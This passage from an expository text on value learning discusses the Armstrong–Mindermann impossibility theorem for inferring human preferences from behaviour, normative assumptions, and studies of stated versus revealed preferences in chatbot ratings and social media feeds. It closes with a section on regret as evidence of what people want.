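Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are either harmless or curable. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, changes nothing about which behaviour is best. The café example in the previous section was a case of a more troublesome ambiguity, in which an observer can pick any number h(s) for each state s and replace R with:

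```
R′(s, a)  =  R(s, a)  +  γ × (expected h of the next state)  −  h(s)
```

Here γ is the weight the person gives to the next step compared with the present one. The person gains h on entering a state and loses it on leaving, so the additions cancel and the behaviour stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even unlimited data from one environment leave h undetermined. But the cancellation depends on where each action leads, so observing the person in a second, sufficiently different environment can remove the ambiguity, as Rawat and Rust report.

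That cure works only if the observer already knows the planner. Otherwise, a new environment only adds entries to the policy. If the observer watches Alice at a buffet, the indifferent account adds her behaviour there to its list, the greedy account adds a reward of 1 for it, and the negated accounts add the same entries with the signs reversed. Her behaviour can never contradict any of these accounts, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what Alice would do everywhere.

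A good fit also does not show that the assumed planner is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the noisy-choice rule can explain any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen. If the person does not choose by that rule, the calculation still returns a definite reward function, but it may not be theirs.

Another reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft objected that existing methods perform well enough even when they don't recover the true reward. This is a fair point about teaching a robot a task that the demonstrator does well. But a system that matches Alice's performance will also reproduce any lapses in what she orders, and an assistant meant to help her eat better needs to know which orders are lapses.

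### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists constantly face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. This preference, known as Occam's razor, resolves most such cases. One might expect it to favour the account in which Alice wants to be healthy but is weak-willed when hungry over one that lists all her actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A program can output a degenerate pair by first generating the simplest compatible pair, sensible or not, and running its planner on its reward function to get the policy. A few more instructions then turn the policy into the degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, they define a planner that ignores the reward function and returns this policy, plus a reward of zero. So each degenerate pair is at most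 slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

To make "slightly" exact, they call a programming language *c-reasonable* if these constructions, and the negation of a pair, never add more than c symbols to the shortest program. They then prove two results for any such language:

- Each of the three degenerate pairs is within c symbols of the simplest compatible pair.
- If (p, R) is compatible, then (−p, −R) is too, and their complexities differ by at most c.

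The second result follows because negating a pair twice gives back the original. If negating a pair adds at most c symbols, negating it back also adds at most c, so the two versions differ in length by at most c symbols.

These proofs are complete, but they are informative only if c is small, which depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs a program a million symbols long. An object's complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. The argument that c is small is therefore semi-formal, but it is hard to doubt for any language that people actually use, because a greedy planner needs little more than a loop that remembers the best action so far, and negation needs a minus sign.

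The further claim that the sensible pair is well above the minimum is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with three arguments. First, the sensible pair has to contain a great deal of detail about human error. In one well-known experiment, for example, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account would have to specify how much stronger, and for whom. Second, people disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an opposing argument. The behaviour alone would not determine which of these judgements to adopt, so any particular sensible pair must contain extra information. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to extract aims from behaviour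 without finding one.

These arguments are weaker than the proofs. The sensible pair is complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that generates all of that behaviour may be something like the sensible pair. In that case the degenerate pairs, which contain the policy, would also contain the sensible pair and be a few symbols longer, so a strict search for the shortest program would find the sensible pair first. The failure of past searches is also poor evidence that simplicity is useless here, because physics is unfinished too and few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

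Critics have taken the comparison with physics further, arguing that one could describe the universe as an empty starting point plus a single law that lists everything that ever happens. This description is the physics equivalent of the indifferent planner. If it doesn't discredit Occam's razor in physics, perhaps the indifferent planner shouldn't discredit it here.

This is a good objection to the conjecture, but a much weaker one to the result about negation. If a physicist adds two minus signs that cancel to a theory, it becomes uglier but makes the same predictions, so the physicist can use either version. An assistant, however, does more than predict with the planner and R. It takes R out and maximises it, and without the planner's minus sign, the one in R no longer cancels. The sensible account might still be shorter by a symbol or two, but that would depend on details such as whether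 the language has a shorter instruction for finding a maximum or a minimum, and it would be reckless to let such details decide whether Alice wants to be healthy.

Other measures of simplicity have similar trouble. Penalising programs that take a long time to run does not exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that one can divide the situations into two groups and use the indifferent account in one and the greedy account in the other. This can split the complexity between the planner and the reward function in whatever proportion the rule demands.

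### Normative assumptions

An observer who wants a single answer has to add a normative assumption. No observation of behaviour can count against such an assumption, whereas the empirical assumption that Alice will order the burger again tomorrow could prove false. Armstrong and Mindermann describe normative assumptions as beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and what approximately rational behaviour looks like. They compare their theorem to David Hume's claim that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without further premises.

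The methods in the previous section already make these assumptions. The noisy-choice rule assumes a positive β, the doughnut-shop model treats temptation as a bias, and some methods treat a person's later regret as a sign that something went wrong. Any method that returns an answer has to make some assumption like these, but designers often do so without noticing. When a programmer sees a system infer that Alice wants burgers, calls this a bug and fixes it, the fix may reflect the programmer's opinions about diet more than Alice's.

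The three degenerate pairs are easy to exclude by name, but this doesn't help much because others are nearly as bad, such as a mixture that switches between degenerate accounts depending on the situation. Nobody knows how many assumptions would be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number would do, and that data could supply the rest. They call one such attempt promising. It starts with a planner that follows the noisy-choice rule, which keeps it away from the absurd accounts, and then adjusts the planner to fit a person who makes systematic errors.

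An agent can fail even under assumptions that sound strong. In the shower robot setting, Everitt and colleagues assume that only a few states give false readings, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that most states are reasonably good. They then construct a case in which an agent that knows some readings are false, and tries to allow for this, still settles permanently in a bad state. With ten risky states, it loses 0.9 per step on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1.

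Some assumptions are strong enough to separate aims from mistakes but are implausible. For example, one could assume that apparent biases are good solutions to the problems human ancestors faced, given limited time and brainpower. This might greatly narrow down the planner, but it would equate a person's goals with the "goals" of evolution, which many people who use contraception would reject.

### People read one another well

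An obvious objection is that people infer each other's aims every day and often get them right. If someone runs for a bus and misses it, nobody thinks he was trying to miss it.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to human observers too, so if people reach similar conclusions about each other, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. This seems correct, and it makes agreement weaker evidence than it looks, because observers with the same assumptions will agree whether or not those assumptions are true. Still, people have similar bodies and needs and share much of their upbringing, so there is decent reason to expect their shared assumptions to be roughly right about buses. There is less reason to be confident about the evening burger, because people disagree about it.

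The human ability to read someone's aims is also hard to copy. It feels easy, as recognising a face does, but nobody can write down the procedure. Human skill is therefore consistent with the theorem. It shows that a usable set of normative assumptions exists, but not in a form that programmers could simply type in.

### Why people value things

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, tries to describe those assumptions in more detail. He starts by noting that people can predict each other's wants when there is no behaviour to observe. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin surely values, such as his health.

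De Font-Reaulx argues that the usual representations of human values leave out this reasoning. A utility function can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and values not having the flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. An algorithm that observes her getting vaccinated might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and would then be unable to infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

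He proposes calculating the value of an outcome as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes, according to the person's own beliefs, to other things they value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Miriam gives the flu a value of −10 and its absence a value of 0. She believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, and she sees nothing good in the injection itself. Then:

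```
value of vaccination  =  (−10 × 0.05)  −  (−10 × 0.20)  =  1.5
```

If she learned that she was already immune, the value of being vaccinated would fall to zero, but an assistant that had stored "vaccinated: 1.5" would keep booking appointments.

The criticism is stronger against utility functions than against reward functions. Reinforcement learning already distinguishes the immediate reward of a state from its long-run value, and a model that includes the flu as a state could assign the reward to that state. De Font-Reaulx accepts that the framework has the basic tools, but objects that value-learning research has not used them to represent reasons. Doing so would be an improvement, particularly for new situations, where a record of past choices is least useful.

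It does not get around the theorem, however, because the inference relies on the normative assumption that people value means according to how well they serve their ends. Without that assumption, the ambiguity returns in the new notation. Suppose Miriam instead gives having the flu a value of +10 and believes that vaccination *raises* her chance of catching it from 5 per cent to 20. The value of vaccination is again 1.5, so she books the same appointment. We reject this account because we assume that people generally dislike being ill and have roughly accurate beliefs about vaccines. Both assumptions are very plausible, but we did not learn them from her appointment.

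De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an assistant should do when a want depends on a false belief. His example is a person who smokes only because they think smoking hardly affects their health. Knowing why they value cigarettes clarifies the question and lets the assistant tell them about the risk, but it does not settle whether the assistant should buy the cigarettes if they don't listen.

### Looking inside the planner

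The theorem concerns an observer who sees only what a person does. Two people with the same policy may have different mental processes, and an observer who could see those processes would have evidence the theorem does not cover.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example, also about a woman called Alice. She holds two kings and has a full house, and her opponent Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged the odds from the cards. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand, but she calls in both cases.

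Now suppose we can read the program Alice is running. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. Anyone who read the code would know which version was trying to win money.

But the reader would be relying on the variable names. If a programmer had labelled the estimate of losing as the estimate of winning, the same code would support the opposite conclusion. Brains have no such labels. The researcher Steven Byrnes raised this problem with Armstrong in an online discussion, asking whether even a perfect model of a brain would help without a further function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns its beliefs, preferences and biases.

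Such a function would contain normative assumptions, so brain data would not remove the need for them, though it would probably make them less arbitrary. If neuroscientists could watch Alice's brain compare the expected benefits of two meals, the account in which she wants nothing and orders by rote would look much less plausible. It is less clear that they could resolve the conflict between her morning and evening preferences. They might find one circuit that is active when she plans her diet and another when she smells chips, and someone would still have to decide which represents what she wants.

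### Language models and human judgements of bias

Armstrong and Mindermann published their paper in 2018, before large language models were in general use. These models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people discuss each other's aims and mistakes. Given the story of the man who buys small bags of Doritos so that he won't eat too many, a current model will readily identify the large bag as a temptation and the small bags as a way to resist it. The problem may therefore seem solved.

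In the theorem's terms, though, speaking and writing are also actions. An observer who knows Alice's complete policy already knows what she would say if asked about every order she placed. The theorem still applies, because some planner would lead her to give the same answers even if she wanted something else. A designer who goes from "people would call this a lapse" to "this was a lapse" has to assume that what people say about aims and mistakes is mostly right. A language model therefore supplies a normative assumption, or many of them, and does not refute the theorem.

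In practice this is a considerable advance. One of the main difficulties in 2018 was that nobody could write the human understanding of other minds into code. Language models provide a rough copy of that understanding without anyone writing it down, and the copy rules out the indifferent and greedy accounts of Alice at once. Anyone worried mainly about those accounts can reasonably worry less.

A harder problem is that the text also contains people's disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions. A model trained on such text can give several verdicts on Alice's burger, and its answer may depend on how the prompt is worded and whose ratings the developers used afterwards. People also write for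 readers who share their assumptions, so they tend to leave out the most obvious ones, which are often those a machine most needs.

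## Stated desires: what people say they want

If we can't tell from Alice's behaviour whether her burger was a lapse, we can ask her. A conversational assistant could easily do this every day. But people state what they want in several ways, and one person's statements may conflict.

When a person gives an *instruction*, they tell a system what to do, as Alice did when she asked her assistant to refuse requests for unhealthy food. A *survey answer* is a reply to a question that someone else chose and worded, often about a situation that has not come up. A *rating* is a person's judgment of one particular output after seeing it. A *statement of priority* is a person's account of how much something matters to them in general. Alice could sincerely put health at the top of her priorities, say in a survey that she is happy with how she eats, give last night's burger five stars and leave her instruction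 in force. If she expresses regret, that is another statement, made after the event.

People also make statements and choices at different times. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) uses the example of asking workers, before retirement age, how likely they would be to retire in good or bad health. A worker has to average over things she will learn only later, such as whether she still likes her colleagues. She may say she is 60 per cent likely to retire and then stay on, without having misreported anything. Her answer may also be biased, but one answer and one choice are not enough to tell whether it was.

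### Speaking is also behaviour

The impossibility theorem applies to Alice's words as well as her orders. A more familiar difficulty is that people speak for many reasons besides informing the listener, and they can be mistaken about themselves. A guest praises a bad dinner to be polite. Someone who would like to be the sort of person who reads the foreign news tells a survey that he does. Someone else says she works best under pressure, but she is wrong. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a paper about language models that borrows the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics, notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers.

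A designer might respond by training a system to detect lies and self-deception. This works where someone can check the facts. If a person claims never to eat after nine, for example, order records can show that he does. But no record can show whether he would *rather* not eat after nine, so the designer has to ask another person to label that statement true or false, and that person has biases and motives too.

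People do agree about some mistakes, however. Almost everyone would call it a mistake to let the last digits of a social security number affect an offer for a bottle of wine, as people did in the experiment mentioned earlier. If the seller compliments some buyers and insults others, and the complimented ones offer more, that looks less like a mistake, and if the exchange is on television it looks quite reasonable. The difference in price could be the same in all three cases, so the judgement must rest on a view about what can sensibly matter to a person, rather than on the prices. On this view, insults matter in a way that random numbers don't. The view doesn't follow from logic alone, because someone could in principle enjoy being swayed by random numbers and be glad to pay for it.

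Much of that view comes from the stories people tell about themselves, in which a few broad motives such as pride, shame and love explain a great deal, and a small isolated preference is just a quirk. Designers could therefore choose the emotions and stories they think important and train a system to recognise them before letting it interpret what people say. This seems better than letting the system form its own categories, because people could at least inspect and dispute the ones it used. But choosing the categories is again a normative assumption.

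### Priorities and ratings in the PRISM dataset

Even a sincere and well-informed statement is hard to use if nobody knows what it refers to. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied this problem using data on 1,396 participants from PRISM, a public dataset that other researchers had collected from crowdworkers in late 2023. Each participant had used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important it was that an AI model be factual, helpful, well written, safe, creative, fair to different viewpoints and in keeping with their own values. Each then held about six conversations. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 scored responses from 21 models. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt by the same person, so differences in raters'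 generosity or in the difficulty of the prompts could not distort the comparison.

Moving a slider costs nothing, and five of the seven attributes averaged above 75. The researchers therefore used relative priorities, meaning how far each slider stood above or below that person's own average. They then asked whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also rewarded it more in their scores. To do this they had to measure how factual or safe each answer was, and they tried three ways:

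| How they measured an attribute | Example for "factual and informative" | Extra reward from people who gave it priority |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of the text chosen to match the attribute | Numbers and capitalised words per hundred words | 0.00 |
| A mixture of twelve text features, weighted to predict people's impressions | The mixture that best predicted how factual people found an answer | 0.33 |
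| The reputation of the model that wrote the answer | How factual other participants, on average, found that model's answers | 0.85 |

The last column gives roughly the extra points a person awarded for a one-standard-deviation increase in the attribute when they had placed it one standard deviation higher among their priorities. People's priorities were clearly related to what they rewarded by this measure, but unrelated by the first.

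The most likely reason is that people who care about facts don't judge an answer by counting its numbers and capital letters. That count had almost no relation to how factual participants found an answer, though they did find longer answers more factual. The zero in the first row is therefore poor evidence that people don't know their own priorities, because the count may not have measured what participants had in mind. Other participants' impressions are much closer to what a person means by "factual".

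Models with a high reputation for one attribute usually had a high reputation for all of them, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the third measure merely picked out good models. They paired each priority with the models' reputation for a different attribute, and the relation disappeared, averaging −0.06 compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs. When they subtracted general reputation, a smaller relation of 0.29 remained. The sliders therefore carried specific information, although part of the third measure's advantage may come from averaging over many raters, which removes noise. The researchers also added the three-way comparison after writing their analysis plan, and the effect is small, at 0.85 points when scores within a conversation typically spanned 52.

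Answer length affected the scores more than any other feature, although none of the sliders covered it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the alternatives scored 5.56 points higher, after allowing for the other features and for which model wrote it. People's relative priorities did not predict how much they rewarded length, but their written comments did. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. The software used to find these requests caught only about a fifth of those an independent reader would have found, so the result rests on the most explicit ones. It is still good evidence that a concrete request can reveal something about a preference that a general priority does not.

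Participants also gave reasons for their choices. Those who said they chose an answer because it was helpful generally also rated it as helpful, but participants' reasons had very little relation to the answers' measurable features, such as length. If length had influenced their choices, they were unlikely to reveal it in their reasons.

In PRISM, people's stated desires helped little in predicting which answers they would prefer. A statistical model fitted to everyone's scores put 65.8 per cent of pairs of answers in the right order. Adding a person's sliders brought no detectable improvement, and adding their written comments raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Switching to a better statistical model, without any personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. People seemed to differ in lasting ways, especially about length, but six conversations were too few to measure one person's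 taste. An assistant with years of conversations might do considerably better. The language models in PRISM also date from 2023 and gave short answers, so the figures may not apply to current models.

### Asking the users of a feed

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, which includes clicks, replies, reposts and time spent looking. They also ask users what they want, through short surveys and "show less" buttons, but get far fewer answers than clicks. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Twitter's engagement ranking gave users what they said they wanted.

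In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user. For comparison, they took the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed. Users then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it chose expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so a company that looked only at time spent would have judged the algorithm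 a success.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by the user's answers. The tweets in the resulting feed were happier, less angry and less partisan. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. In the Facebook audit described earlier, deliberate judgements were less biased by race and religion than clicks were. Political bias seems to be different, because many people will defend it when asked. Asking people what they want may therefore remove only the prejudices they would disown.

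It is too early to conclude that feeds based on stated preferences would become echo chambers. The re-ranking could draw on only twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Users might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if there had been more of them. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds, which contained about as much material from the other side as the engagement feed did. Their chosen order resembled the engagement ranking less than a random order did.

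The wording and format of the question matter here too. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds built from an interview with feeds built from a form users filled in. Participants approved of 56 per cent of posts in the interview-based feed, against 50 per cent in their ordinary one. The form brought no reliable improvement. The gain from the interview is modest, but it suggests that some of the apparent conflict between what people say and what they like comes from asking badly.

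Another part of the conflict is between different kinds of choice. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about basic values such as tradition, caring and independence. They compared each person's ranking of these values with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts the person followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ones the algorithm promoted ran slightly against the person's stated values, with an average correlation of −0.15. In a replication, the correlation for promoted posts was still negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

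Following an account is as much a choice as replying to a post. Likes and reposts also agreed with users' stated values, but the correlation for replies was close to zero. People often reply to a post because they object to it, and X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Plausibly, people argue with posts they dislike and are then shown more of them, but Epstein and colleagues observed only 961 likes, reposts and replies and did not test this mechanism directly. If this explanation is right, X could bring its feed closer to users' stated values by giving less weight to replies, without asking users what they value.

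### A user with two selves

An engagement ranking could fail its users even if the company cared only about their happiness. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a kind party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, but this guest was hoping that someone would take the crisps away.

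They model a user as two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and would like to leave after seeing enough. The impulsive self reacts to each item, and if an item hooks it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
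- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self wants to be there. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, the user has had enough but stays until an item fails to hook them. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. So:

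```
expected benefit  =  (v − W)/(1 − q)  −  pW/(1 − p)
expected length   =  1/(1 − q)  +  p/(1 − p)
```

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self does not open the app. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
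| More moreish | 0.8 | 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

The second and fourth rows have sessions of the same average length, but one is worth 10 to the user and the other nothing. A company that sees only session length cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making the content more moreish, engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit. But if gripping items are also more valuable, some moreishness can leave the user better off.

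Surveys could supplement behavioural data. A company might ask a small sample of users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If the changes that lengthen sessions also lower satisfaction, the content is like crisps, easy to keep consuming but not satisfying, and the company should rely less on engagement as a measure of what users want. This is a sensible use of scarce survey answers, because the company needs them only to identify the kind of content and can learn the rest from clicks.

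In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. A critic could object to this as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden objected to the idea of a rational agent inside a psychological shell. Some people's reflective selves are anxious about wasting time, and these people may be better off on evenings when they ignore that anxiety.

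Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, uses the model to ask what it would take for a user to train the algorithm. In one example, someone at work wants calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The reflective self decides whether to start listening, and the impulsive self decides how long to continue. People listen to the singer's songs for longer, so the algorithm favors them.

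Suppose that calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8. If she accepts whatever comes, she gets 8 each time. In the simplest case, if she refuses the singer once, she gets nothing now and calm music from then on. Let γ be the weight she gives each recommendation compared with the one before it. Refusing is worthwhile when 10γ is greater than 8. Shirali expresses this as the number of recommendations she effectively looks ahead, 1/(1 − γ):

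```
1/(1 − γ)  >  r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))  =  10 / (10 − 8)  =  5
```

She has to look more than five recommendations ahead. If the singer were worth 9.5, she would have to look more than 20 ahead, because she would give up almost as much by refusing and gain very little each time afterwards. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead accepts what the algorithm recommends. The threshold applies when enough other users want the tempting content that the algorithm would recommend it by default, so how hard it is for her to get calm music depends partly on other users' preferences.

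A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance, because the user can keep some of the enjoyment of the tempting content while signalling that she wants something else. If she listens to the singer's songs for twice as long as calm music and pressing the button lowers her utility by 1, the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5. This theoretical result assumes that she knows what each kind of music is worth to her and that the algorithm has accurate information about how users like her behave. But it gives a clear reason to let people state their preferences directly, since otherwise they can express them only by giving up things they enjoy.

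### Do statements deserve more authority than choices?

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than stated desires, because people can say they want something without giving anything up. A person who says he would pay more for ethical coffee may be telling the interviewer what she seems to want to hear. He may also have picked up his aspirations from other people. Suppose he tells his assistant that he wants to read serious novels, mainly because his friends do, but he watches football every evening and enjoys it. An assistant that held him to his statement would be serving his friends' tastes. Choices at least make people give something up, whereas participants using the PRISM sliders could mark everything as important, and 33 of them gave all seven attributes exactly the same score.

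The objection that stated desires are cheap talk is strongest when the speaker gains by misleading the listener. Someone telling her own music player what she likes has little reason to lie, and in Shirali's model a button helps her more when it is easier to press. Aspirations picked up from other people are harder to deal with, because the person believes what he is saying. But people pick up behavior from others too, and the same person may have started watching football to fit in at work.

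One reason to ask people what they want is that their choices may be compulsive. A man who checks his phone eighty times a day has not decided each time that he wants to. A system that learns from every click in effect gives his impulses far more weight than what he wants on reflection. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that behavioural data over-represent fast, emotional reactions because these are frequent and easy to predict, and recommends measuring behaviour, preferences and values separately. Choices are also limited to what is on offer, whereas people can ask for something that isn't there and explain why they want it.

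There is no good case for a general rule that favors what people say over what they choose, or the reverse. A specific request about something the person knows well, such as the length of an answer, deserves a lot of weight. A general priority deserves less until someone has worked out what it means in practice. A choice that the person made in a second and would be embarrassed to explain also deserves less. The PRISM and X results both support roughly this distinction.

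Instructions have authority beyond what they reveal about a person's desires. If Alice tells her assistant not to order fast food, it has some reason to obey even if it has good evidence that she would enjoy a burger, since the decision is hers. But ranking statements above choices would not settle her case, because she later cancels the instruction, so her words support both sides. Under the two-selves model, the assistant should follow the earlier instruction, assuming that her reflective self gave it. But she may also have thought carefully about the cancellation, at the end of a bad week, and concluded that one burger would do her good.

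## Regret as evidence of what a person wanted

Alice's instructions about fast food conflict, but what she says the morning after the burger might show which of them was the lapse. If she regrets the order, she is calling her own choice a mistake, and a record of choices never contains that judgement. An observer could also call the burger a mistake, but would be relying on their own views about burgers and hunger rather than Alice's. Alice has also eaten the burger by then, so she no longer has to guess what it would be like.

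Armstrong, who co-developed the impossibility theorem, proposed using this kind of judgement in his post *Normative assumptions*. He suggests assuming that people's feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about their reward functions. He treats this normative assumption as part of the definition of what a person wants. A commenter replied that someone who believes in an independent fact about what is good could use the same rule as evidence of that fact.

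### The sword and the iPhone

In Armstrong's example, a person receives a present, which is equally likely to be a sword or an iPhone, and then says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". Suppose this person says they are happy whenever they get the sword and unhappy whenever they get the iPhone. Their reward function has four weights, any of which may be negative:

- α is the extra reward from getting the sword instead of the iPhone.
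- β is the extra reward from saying "happy" instead of "unhappy", whatever the present.
- γ is a further reward for saying "happy" after getting the sword.
- δ is a further reward for saying "happy" after getting the iPhone.

The last three weights treat speaking purely as an act, as if the words had no meaning. Armstrong considers two planners, a rational one that always takes the higher reward and an anti-rational one that always takes the lower. The person's words then imply:

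```
if rational:        β + γ ≥ 0   and   β + δ ≤ 0
if anti-rational:   β + γ ≤ 0   and   β + δ ≥ 0
```

Neither line mentions α, because chance selected the present and the person decided only what to say. Someone who would rather have had the iPhone therefore fits the observations just as well as someone who wanted the sword. That leaves four accounts:

| What the person wants | Planner | Why they praise the sword and complain about the iPhone |
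|---|---|---|
| The sword | Rational | They want to tell the truth, and do |
| The sword | Anti-rational | They want to lie, but fail and tell the truth |
| The iPhone | Rational | They want to lie, and do |
| The iPhone | Anti-rational | They want to tell the truth, but fail and lie |

If we assume that regret is truthful, the complaint about the iPhone implies α ≥ 0, which rules out both accounts in which the person prefers the iPhone. The assumption does not rule out the failed liar, because it requires only that the person's words match what they want. The failed liar wants the sword and would find it rewarding to deny this, but tells the truth through incompetence.

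To exclude the failed liar, we have to watch the person do something besides talk. Suppose they can act to raise or lower their chance of getting the sword. If they get it and are happy with it, they look rational if they had tried to get it and anti-rational if they had tried to avoid it. A sceptic could still propose a planner that is rational about presents and anti-rational about speech, but that planner is more complicated, which now counts against it. Simplicity could not help before, because the negated version of any account is about as simple as the original. The regret assumption now rules out the negated version, because negation turns a wish for the sword into a wish for the iPhone. After enough variations on the experiment, we could be fairly confident that the person is rational and wants the sword.

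This works if people's expressions of regret are always correct, and Armstrong says this assumption is "kinda" a good one. Someone who unwraps the iPhone in front of the beloved, rather formal aunt who bought it will say they are delighted, whether or not they are. Someone else's grumbling may be about a different present. An observer who makes exceptions for such cases needs a rule for when regret counts. If that rule is complicated, simplicity no longer helps the observer choose between accounts of what a person wanted. The observer can save almost any account by adding another situation in which the person's regret was not sincere. Armstrong thinks the weaker assumption, that stated regret is often correct, is still somewhat useful.

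### Why someone might be sorry

Sincere regret can also have several causes, which justify different conclusions. Suppose a man says, "I wish I hadn't bought that car."

A man who regrets buying a car may have decided badly. For example, he may have skipped the inspection because the seller was in a hurry, and then the gearbox failed within a week. Regret is most useful in this case because it separates what he wanted from the mistake he made. He wanted a reliable car all along, and next time an assistant should urge him to have the car inspected.

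Or he may have been unlucky. Suppose a mechanic approved the car, and then a tree fell on it. His regret shows only that he would rather have an undamaged car, which was already clear. Like Alice when the salad made her ill, he may have had no decision loss, and an assistant would be wrong to infer from his regret that it should steer him away from inspected cars.

A third possibility is that he learned something new. The car runs well, but he has found out that his neighbour was selling a better one for less. An assistant can infer what he would have chosen if he had known, and that it would have been worth asking around. It should not infer that he reasoned badly from what he knew at the time.

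Finally, his values may have changed. Two years later he has come to care about the climate and wishes he had bought an electric car. His regret is useful for deciding what to suggest when he next buys a car, but it is poor evidence of what he wanted at the time. If the assistant revises its record of his earlier preferences to match, it will attribute to him values he did not yet hold.

People rarely sort their regrets this way. *At Least I Tried*, a paper on regret about action and inaction, describes regret as a judgement that both the decision process and the outcome fell short, so a bad outcome can easily make a sound decision feel like a poor one. People can also regret a choice without wishing they had chosen differently. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, distinguishes preferring overall not to have done something from recognising that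 it had a bad side. A father who misses the sports car he gave up for an estate car might make the same choice again. The assistant would have to ask him what he is sorry about, and whether he would now choose differently given only what he knew then.

### How regret changes with time

What people say they regret also depends on when they are asked. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to compare two investors who had each missed out on $1,200, one by switching shares and the other by deciding not to switch, and 92 per cent said the one who had switched felt more regret. Yet people looking back on their lives often talk about what they failed to do.

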